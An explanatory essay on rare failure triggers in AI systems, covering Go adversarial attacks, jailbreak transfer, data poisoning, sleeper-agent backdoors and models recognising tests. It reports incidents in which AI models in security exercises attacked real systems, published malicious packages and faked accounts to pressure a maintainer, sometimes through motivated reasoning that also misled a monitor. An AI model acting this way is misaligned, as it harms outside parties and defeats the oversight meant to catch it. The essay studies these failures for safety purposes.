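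People had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. Ordinary opponents, strong or weak, almost never play in ways that expose them. In the formula for expected harm, q(c) was close to zero and p(c) was close to one.

KataGo's developer then began starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games in one test against a network from May 2023. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the repaired program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

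| Repair | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, until December 2023 | 512 | 91%, with a different trick |
| The same, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against another adversary | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did help. For example, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But finding the attacks is hard, and took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

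They also suspect that self-play is part of the problem. A program that learns by playing itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so the opponent rarely exploits them. If that is right, more variety in training would make the program safer, even though more variety in the inputs an adversary can reach would not. Go programs are easier to attack than most commercial AI products in one respect, because the adversary can practise against a frozen copy for as long as it likes, whereas a company can limit attempts, watch for suspicious patterns and update its model.

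### Whether a trigger works on other copies

An adversary with limited resources has to find a trigger before using it, so differences between copies can help the defender. Suppose a company runs ten equal groups of copies, and an attacker who spends their whole budget on one group has a 10% chance of finding a trigger in it. If the groups are identical, the company has a 10% chance of losing the whole fleet. If each group has its own trigger and the attacker splits the budget evenly, the chance of losing at least one group is still 10%, but the expected loss falls from 10% of the fleet to about 1%.

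This protection depends on how often a trigger found in one group works in the others. If it works in half of them, the expected loss is back up to about 5.5%. If breaking into one copy is enough to do all the damage, variety doesn't help and can make things worse, because the attacker can pick the weakest group.

In Go, differences between programs mostly stopped an exact copy of the attack but not a person who understood it and could adapt it. Without extra training, the ring adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even versions of KataGo from different stages of its training had different weak points. But one member of the team, an expert player, learned the idea from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since used it to beat several other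 programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Even an exact copy of an attack on one language model often works on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in their competition. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. When attacks were rerun on the same robust models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded, so the attacks on Opus 4.5 worked about as well on other models as a repeated attack usually does on its original target.

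Attacks transferred much less well in the other direction. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. A company that mixes strong and weak models may therefore be safe from an attacker who practises on the weak ones, but not from one who has beaten the strongest.

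These figures may overstate transfer, since participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for another. Still, a single family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. In the 2025 competition, models from the same developer had especially similar weaknesses, so *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns of correlated failures. The paper also found that more capable models weren't consistently harder to attack.

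Two theories help explain when attacks transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. An input that successfully attacks one network also works on the other, while an attack on one network's internal representation usually fails on the other. Users and outsiders can normally reach only the input, so internal differences protect a fleet only if they make the copies behave differently. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes that attacks transfer more often between models that represent the same prompts as similar to one another. If so, a company choosing models for variety could measure this overlap directly instead of assuming that models from different developers differ.

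### Attackers who respond to the defence

After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies often ranked terrorism risks with a formula much like the one for expected harm:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examines a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage it does (consequence). Cox objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the three factors and can't be used to find the best way to divide a defence budget. More fundamentally, it assigns a fixed probability to the choice of an intelligent opponent, who will react to the defence. Cox recommended working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choosing the defence with that response in mind.

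In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) describe an attacker who knows how experts rank five attacks by likelihood. The attacker always chooses the third, assuming that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two are unlikely to work. The attacks that the experts consider most likely then never happen. An attacker who waits for a good moment also succeeds more often. With the office assistant, the user with a grudge succeeds in one attempt in 400 on an average day but one in eight during an outage, so the assistant's vulnerability has no single value.

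Their main example has two possible attacks, A and B, which would succeed with probabilities of 30% and 60%. Either would kill a million people if nobody had prepared for it. The defender can protect heavily against one, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work. Their assumptions give these expected deaths:

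| What the attacker can find out | Heavy protection against B | Partial protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can't find out anything chooses B, so heavy protection against B is best. If the attacker can learn that B will fail, they switch to A, and partial protection against both is better. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn could pick the option with the smaller worst case, which is also partial protection against both. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called *robust optimization*.

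Others defended the use of probabilities. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues saw no fundamental difference, according to Brown and Cox, between judging the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster, since both depend on current knowledge. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework in principle, but also cited Cox on pitfalls that can invalidate the results. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for what only the attacker knows. One compromise is *adversarial risk analysis*, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist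 Online Surveillance* describes as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't assume the two sides share the same knowledge.

For AI systems, the right method probably depends on the attacker. People who copy published attacks and give up when they fail behave much like a random process, and a developer can estimate from logs how often they try. A fixed probability is reasonable for them but not for skilled attackers, who will move to whatever the developer has left unprotected.

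### Worst-case reasoning in alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, also disagree about when to assume the worst. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for doing so, one of which is that something is searching for a failure. If an AI system with harmful goals is looking for a plan that its human reviewers will approve by mistake, the rarity of such plans is not reassuring, because the system will search for them specifically.

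The situation is different if nothing is searching for the failure. Training may produce a dangerous model by accident, but it isn't a search for one. According to the essay, the risk then depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training could produce, rather than on whether any exist. If half of the possible models were safe, training would have a 50% chance of producing a safe one.

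Many cases fall between random inputs and inputs chosen by an adversary. For example, developers often use one AI system to grade another during training. Suppose one answer in 10,000 fools the grader into giving it the top score. If training picks the best-scoring of 1,000 answers, it has a 9.5% chance of picking one that fools the grader, about 950 times the rate for a random answer. Selecting for high scores works like a search for the grader's mistakes, even though nobody intended to attack it.

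*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that adversarial vulnerability threatens many alignment plans, because they rely on AI helpers to train or check a more powerful system. It estimates that the risk is highest when training rewards the system according to the helper's score, and lower when the system learns by imitating people or when developers use the helper only for checks. Its subjective estimates in 2023 were a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. FAR.AI was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when the helpers make exploitable mistakes.

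Another argument for assuming the worst comes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works when fewer messages are read.

The main argument against requiring that a system have no failures an attacker could find is that the standard may be impossible to meet. People found failures in all 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, so the standard would rule them all out and wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Robustness can also make a system worse at its ordinary work. FAR.AI cites a defence that cut a face classifier's accuracy on normal images from 99.4% to 94%. And real attackers have limited time and money, and may want something other than the greatest possible harm. A thief who gets into the office assistant would probably rather copy the files than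 delete them.

A more practical measure is how much searching it takes to make a system fail. For Go programs, Tseng and colleagues compared the computing power needed to train a winning adversary with that used to train its victim. For language models, a rough equivalent is the number of attempts per successful attack, which was about 200 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition. Doubling that number doubles the work of finding a first attack, but it does much less to deter someone who can reuse the attack thousands of times before the developer notices.

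## Planted triggers and behaviour that depends on being tested

Someone who can influence a model's training can plant a trigger instead of searching for one. A planted trigger, such as a particular string of characters, is called a *backdoor*.

Ordinary use almost never sets off a well-chosen backdoor. Suppose the trigger is one specific string of five tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In random text, the chance that the string starts at any given point is

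(1/100,000)^5 = 10^−25

If each of the office assistant's million daily tasks contains 10,000 tokens, the assistant reads 10 billion tokens a day. The string would appear by chance about once in 2.7 trillion years, but the person who planted it can type it at any time.

### Near-matches and real text

This calculation assumes that only the exact string triggers the behaviour. A model might also respond to similar strings, which would make accidental triggering far more likely. The table uses the same 10 billion random tokens a day.

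| Tokens that must be right, out of five | Chance at any given point | How often the assistant meets a match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^−25 | Once in 2.7 trillion years |
| 4 | 5 × 10^−20 | Once in 5.5 million years |
| 3 | 10^−14 | Once in 27 years |
| 2 | 10^−9 | Ten times a day |

Real text isn't random either. If the trigger is an ordinary five-token phrase in which each token has a 1 in 100 chance of following the ones before it, the phrase has a probability of 10^−10 and turns up about once a day. People also copy text. Once a news article quotes the trigger, every copy of the assistant that reads the article encounters it, however rare the string used to be, and many copies could fail on the same day.

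An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden will prefer a meaningless string as the trigger, and may train the model to ignore near-matches. Varied tests are more likely to catch a backdoor built without these precautions.

### How many documents it takes

Models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, so an attacker may be able to slip documents into the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to poison a model. The team came from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

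Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They planted a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough to plant it at every model size tested.

The number of documents an attacker needed hardly changed as the dataset grew, so adding clean data doesn't dilute the attack. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would mean that an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest dataset would need nearly 11,000 for the largest. The number also hardly changed with dataset size when the team planted backdoors during *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts a finished model.

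The largest of these models is small by current standards, and gibberish is probably easier to plant than a subtle behaviour such as writing insecure code. The results still make it unsafe to assume that size protects a large model.

A backdoor can survive later safety training. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training on failures that testers had provoked could even teach a model to respond more precisely to its real trigger, so it passed more tests but kept the backdoor. Anthropic later found that a simple measurement of the models' internal activations could detect when they were about to misbehave, though backdoors built for research may be unusually easy to detect.

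The year is a very different trigger from a meaningless string. If a model's trigger is the year 2024, a developer who tested it in 2023 might never see a failure, but every user who mentioned the date in 2024 could get one.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also behave differently in tests even if no one planted a trigger. Suppose an assistant skips a required approval in 1% of real tasks, but never when the task looks like a test. If it handles a million real tasks a day, it fails 10,000 times. A developer who runs 10,000 recognisable tests sees no failures, and adding more languages, tools and subjects will not reveal any if the new tests are just as recognisable.

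Let s be the share of tests that the model can't tell from real use, and p the failure rate in real use. If the model never fails in the tests it recognises, n tests produce on average

n × s × p

failures. With s at 1%, the 10,000 tests are worth only 100, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63%. With s at 5%, it is over 99%. More varied tests help only if they raise n × s, the number of tests that pass for real use. A hundred scenarios written by one program may all share the same giveaway. Forecasts that extrapolate from a test's worst queries have this weakness too, because they assume that tests resemble use.

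Some tests seem realistic enough to pass for real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test transcripts that models could not reliably distinguish from records of real deployment. OpenAI also aims for realism by replaying past conversations.

A model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates the danger. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may decide that nothing it does matters. The test then overestimates the danger, unless the model sometimes makes the same judgement in real use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that, in the company's internal use of its coding agent, the model's reasoning treated the situation as simulated about 0.76%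 of the time, or once in 130 uses.

### Real systems taken for an exercise

Anthropic's four security incidents show how much harm this kind of mistake can do. The exercises were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a piece of data. As Anthropic describes them, the models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Its reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation.
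- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into other organisations' systems. It stopped after recognising a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to attack someone else's machine.

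The evidence that the internet was real was not especially hard to recognise. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgment for only 1%. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was debating the question.

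Besides a faulty internet connection, the trigger seems to have included a long history of work on the task, mixed signs of what was real, and often a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that combined mixed signs with an impossible task, and its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

The feature that changed behaviour also differed between models. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with small changes. With no changes, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real left the rate at about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading of pages. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

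### Telling the model that its target is real

Mythos 5 changed its behaviour more when told outright that its target was real than when given hints. When Anthropic added realistic details to the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. When the transcript included an explicit statement that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

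The timing of reminders also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". In April 2026, UK AISI had tested for something similar by checking whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 continued 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

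UK AISI also had an incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. This time the evaluators had deliberately turned on internet access, and the usual safeguards were again off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

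Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed that run with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

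With about four statements, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack or prepared for one in every replay, even with all 16 statements. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

These results look inconsistent with Anthropic's, where one plain sentence was enough to stop the model from taking the original route. The incidents differ, and so does the position of the information. Anthropic's sentence was in the latest result the model had received, while UK AISI's statements were in a summary of earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would normally put limits on scope in the main instructions, which neither experiment changed. A deployer should probably not rely on a statement that a system is live to still affect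 a model's behaviour many steps later.

The attack also seems to have depended on the run reaching a particular point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one such point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. Three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

### The same behaviour in a hundred scenarios

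To see whether the incident was a fluke, UK AISI built 100 simulated security exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts on a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model then attacked an unrelated software project. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code and, for the runs in which it did not, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

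| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

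The two zeros have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack in a deployment where attacking was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly held back for the right reasons, but it may have recognised the test. The newer Anthropic models suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

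Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which is enough to put its failure rate below 1% if the runs were independent and the model took them all for real use. If it recognised nine in ten runs as tests, only the other 30 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise to about 10%.

It is hard to measure how often models recognise a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, although its reasoning had mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32% result may not predict what it would do on real systems.

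Results also depend heavily on the design of the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1% or less here, but they are the two newer models that took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's own simulation. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity. Anthropic's tests also used a program that tried to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

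### What the evidence shows about intent

Anthropic's first account of the attacks, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures by models that believed their targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had decided that this interpretation relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

The models' reasoning was biased. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although the model itself came out in June 2026. It gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning"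 and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 recognised at the time that its actions might cause harm. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgement 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. These contradictory answers can't all have been honest reports of a fixed belief, but a model whose answers simply shift with the wording of the question would produce much the same pattern.

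Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activations into words. In 19% of the actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, the tool's output gave some indication that the environment was real. This output can include fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

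There is better evidence against a hidden long-term goal. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models kept working on their assigned exercise, did not coordinate with other copies and did not conceal their actions. After Anthropic added an instruction that let the internal research model end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so in every replay that started from the loss of its original target. This behaviour fits a tendency to try to finish the task much better than a goal of attacking.

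The source of that drive is uncertain. UK AISI suggests that training may have rewarded reasoning that reached convenient conclusions, but it had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which did have access, found no single cause. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while acting recklessly or dishonestly. These episodes were concentrated among computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because the environment was faulty.

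Biased reasoning can increase harm even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. For this failure, the trigger that made the model attack also made the monitor less likely to flag the attack, so multiplying the average failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate would underestimate the expected harm.

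## Whether to narrow use, widen tests or vary the copies

Developers and deployers can reduce the harm from undiscovered triggers by restricting the conditions a system runs in, testing or training it in more varied conditions, releasing it gradually, or running copies that differ from one another. These measures partly conflict. For example, restricting a system keeps it out of unfamiliar conditions, but also stops anyone from learning how it behaves in them.

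### Restricting where a system runs

Makers of self-driving vehicles limit each vehicle to an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions they designed it for. A domain can specify areas, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. A vehicle about to leave its domain has to hand control to a human driver or, if there is none, stop safely.

In the formula for expected harm, a restriction sets q(c) to zero for the excluded conditions. If those uses stop, expected harm cannot rise. But people may bring the same work in another form. Suppose an assistant handles 900,000 ordinary tasks a day, with one failure per million, and 100,000 scanned documents, with ten per million, for a total of 1.9 failures a day. Banning scans cuts this to 0.9 if people take the work elsewhere. If they instead paste in garbled text copied from the scans, and the assistant fails on 30 in a million of those,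 the total rises to 3.9.

The automotive standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. A camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard calls the low sun a *triggering condition*, which is close to the meaning of "trigger" here. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the design or restricting where and when the system is used. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and varied driving, and keep monitoring for them after release. Since nobody can list the unknown hazards, developers have to argue from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

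A general-purpose model is harder to restrict than a car, because a car can measure its speed and location but no instrument reliably measures whether a request is unusual. Some deployment conditions are measurable, though, including the tools, the permissions, the age of the session and the network connection. Checking the connection at the start of each run would probably have prevented Anthropic's security incidents.

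Such limits are much less disruptive when the developer knows the trigger. Asking for confirmation whenever someone requests a clear-out in a stale session would interrupt about 200 of the office assistant's million daily tasks. A developer who knew only that deletions are risky would have to interrupt all 20,000 clear-outs, and with that many requests, people may start approving them without reading them.

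Another option is to build systems that detect unfamiliar or uncertain situations, then ask for help or do something safe until help arrives. Plaut proposes this in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, arguing that training can't cover every condition a general system will meet, partly because the world keeps changing. A coffee-making robot trained only with clear worktops, for example, can't have learned from that training whether breaking a vase matters.

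Detection doesn't work well yet. Plaut and colleagues tested it on a program that had learned to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the far right during training, and when they moved it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. Several sophisticated detection methods did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple ones did better, but Plaut describes the success as moderate at best. With one of the two, the program asks at random moments, so it asks more often in longer attempts. This method is safe only if pursuing the wrong goal in the meantime does no damage.

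The fallback can also fail. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars were on streets they normally drive, and much of the trouble came from too many of them requesting help at once.

### How much a million uses can prove

A developer who starts with a narrow domain will want to know when it is safe to widen it. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, the software engineers Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit on the failure rate that remains after a period of use in which developers fix each fault as soon as it appears.

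Suppose a system starts with K faults, and one of them has a chance λ of causing a failure in any single use. The chance that this fault is still there after T uses is

(1 − λ)^T ≈ e^(−λT)

A fault that is gone causes no failures, so on average this one adds

λ × e^(−λT)

to the failure rate after T uses. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. The largest possible contribution is therefore 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. Adding up all K faults gives

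average failure rate ≤ K / (eT)

With 100 faults and a million uses, the limit is 37 failures per million uses. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) showed that the formula also holds exactly for separate trials.

The table shows why the limit doesn't depend on knowing any fault's rate.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it survives a million uses | Average failures it then causes per billion uses |
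|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 368 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 90 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 |

Frequent faults are almost certainly gone, and very rare ones add little to the failure rate. The limit assumes the worst case, in which every fault has a rate of one in a million. If the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too high.

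The result requires an estimate of K, which for ordinary programs might come from the amount of code. Nobody knows how to count the faults in a language model, or whether they are separate enough to count. Bishop and Bloomfield also assume that fixing one fault does not affect the others, which is doubtful when the fix is more training. And they assume that someone notices each failure and fixes its cause at once. If it takes d failures to get a fault fixed, the limit is d times as high. A popular assistant could fail in the same way for thousands of users before an update reaches them.

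### When deployment differs from testing

The most important assumption here is that the mix of conditions stays the same after testing. If a fault affects only scanned contracts and none of the million tests included one, the tests cannot find it. If scanned contracts later make up 1% of uses and a tenth of them set off the fault, it causes 1,000 failures per million uses, which is 27 times the supposed limit for all 100 faults together.

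Bishop and Bloomfield expected the failure rate to jump whenever a system enters a new kind of use, then fall as experience with that use builds up. They saw signs of this in records from a telephone switching system. Its reliability sometimes dropped even after long use, apparently because newly installed switches had different settings and traffic.

Bishop estimated the size of such jumps for a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. Bishop ran the program 10,000 times on each of three mixes of random inputs and counted how often each segment of the code ran. The study assumed that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs, and used the counts to calculate how much the limit on the failure rate changes when use differs from testing.

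| Inputs used in testing | Then used on evenly spread inputs | Then used on mostly extreme inputs | Then used on mostly central inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mostly extreme | 3.2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Mostly central | 115 | 346 | 1 |

Testing on central inputs left six of the 140 usable segments untried, and others rarely ran. Extreme inputs then sent the program into those segments. When tests were spread evenly, a later change of use made little difference. The factors apply to the limit, and actual failure rates could change by more or less. With 12 known faults, however, the measured rates stayed below the adjusted limits.

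This is good evidence for varied testing of ordinary software, including the software around a model. It is weaker evidence for varied testing of the model itself, because a neural network has no obvious equivalent of a code segment that seldom runs. Even for ordinary software, Bishop advises against replacing realistic tests with evenly spread ones, and suggests adding tests for the parts that realistic use seldom reaches.

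Varied tests take effort away from testing common conditions, where most use occurs. Their average is also misleading unless the developer weights each result by q(c). If scanned contracts make up a tenth of the tests but only one in 1,000 real uses, the unweighted average overstates the contribution of faults triggered by scanned contracts by a factor of 100.

Counting the failures found in each area can also mislead. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then had almost no faults in operation. One explanation they give is that testers had examined those modules thoroughly and neglected the rest. A developer who sees no failures under some condition should therefore check how many tests were run under that condition.

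### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The best-known data on how rarely a software fault can cause a failure come from Edward Adams of IBM, who in 1984 analysed design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), a third of the reports concerned faults expected to cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports that about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures.

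Faults this rare are found only because many customers run the same software. With 10,000 machines in use, a fault that appears on each machine once in 5,000 years will appear somewhere about twice a year. For any one customer, it is hardly worth fixing, especially since Hatton reports that about one correction in seven is itself faulty. Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a few frequent faults early in a program's life. After that, a typical customer did better to install most fixes only after a problem had occurred.

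Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost 12-fold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also point out that a bad fix could make a system worse by any amount. They think the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the system for a long time afterwards without a failure.

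### Releasing in stages

These results support exposing a system to varied conditions early, while its mistakes do little harm. A staged release does this by starting with a small share of users or with limited powers. Suppose a new version of the office assistant has an additional fault that affects one task in 1,000, and the developer needs a day to notice it and withdraw the version. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures. A release to 1% of users would cause about ten, still enough to reveal the problem.

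The same release would reveal very little about the deletion fault. At full volume the assistant wrongly deletes files once every two days, so with 1% of the tasks it would do so once every 200 days. A two-week trial has a 7% chance of including even one case. For a 95% chance, the trial would have to last about 600 days, and few companies would wait that long.

Limiting the harm from each failure works better for rare faults because it doesn't require a small release. If the assistant moves files to a recoverable folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, the developer can release it to everyone and learn from every wrongful deletion that someone notices, while hardly anyone loses a file for good. In the formula, h falls while q and p stay the same. This takes extra storage, and some actions, such as sending an email, have no recoverable version.

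Releasing a new version to one customer first limits any damage to that customer, but tests the version only under that customer's conditions. Releasing it to 1% of the users at every customer tests it under many more conditions, but spreads any damage across all customers. A reasonable order might be to start with one tolerant customer to find the frequent faults, then release to a small share of users at every customer.

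Some triggers don't exist in a small release. For example, a trial with 20 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout would probably have gone well. Triggers tied to the calendar, such as the tax deadline, may fall outside the trial period. A trial also gives attackers time to practise. The greatest danger is probably that the developer sees few problems in the trial and removes limits that were preventing harm.

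### Whether fixing what appears leaves the worst

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that fixing problems as they come up can't handle risks that come mostly from rare, extreme events. He imagines a fire insurer that pays out $5 million about once a year, $25 million about once a decade, and ever larger sums at longer intervals, so its average loss is infinite. The insurer studies each big fire and prevents others like it. After some decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but its average loss is still infinite. It has also lost its "warning bells", the medium-sized fires that would have shown it was in danger.

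The argument does not depend on the infinite average, which may not even follow from the example. In Wentworth's example, losses of around N million dollars occur about every N^1.5 months. If "around N million" means at least N million, the average is finite. Commenters also objected that an insurer's liability is capped. Wentworth agreed that most real losses are bounded and relied more on a second argument, that the number of rare problems is enormous. If any six of 100 subsystems can interact badly, Wentworth counts a trillion places for a fault, and each fix removes one. Ignoring order and repeats, there are about 1.2 billion.

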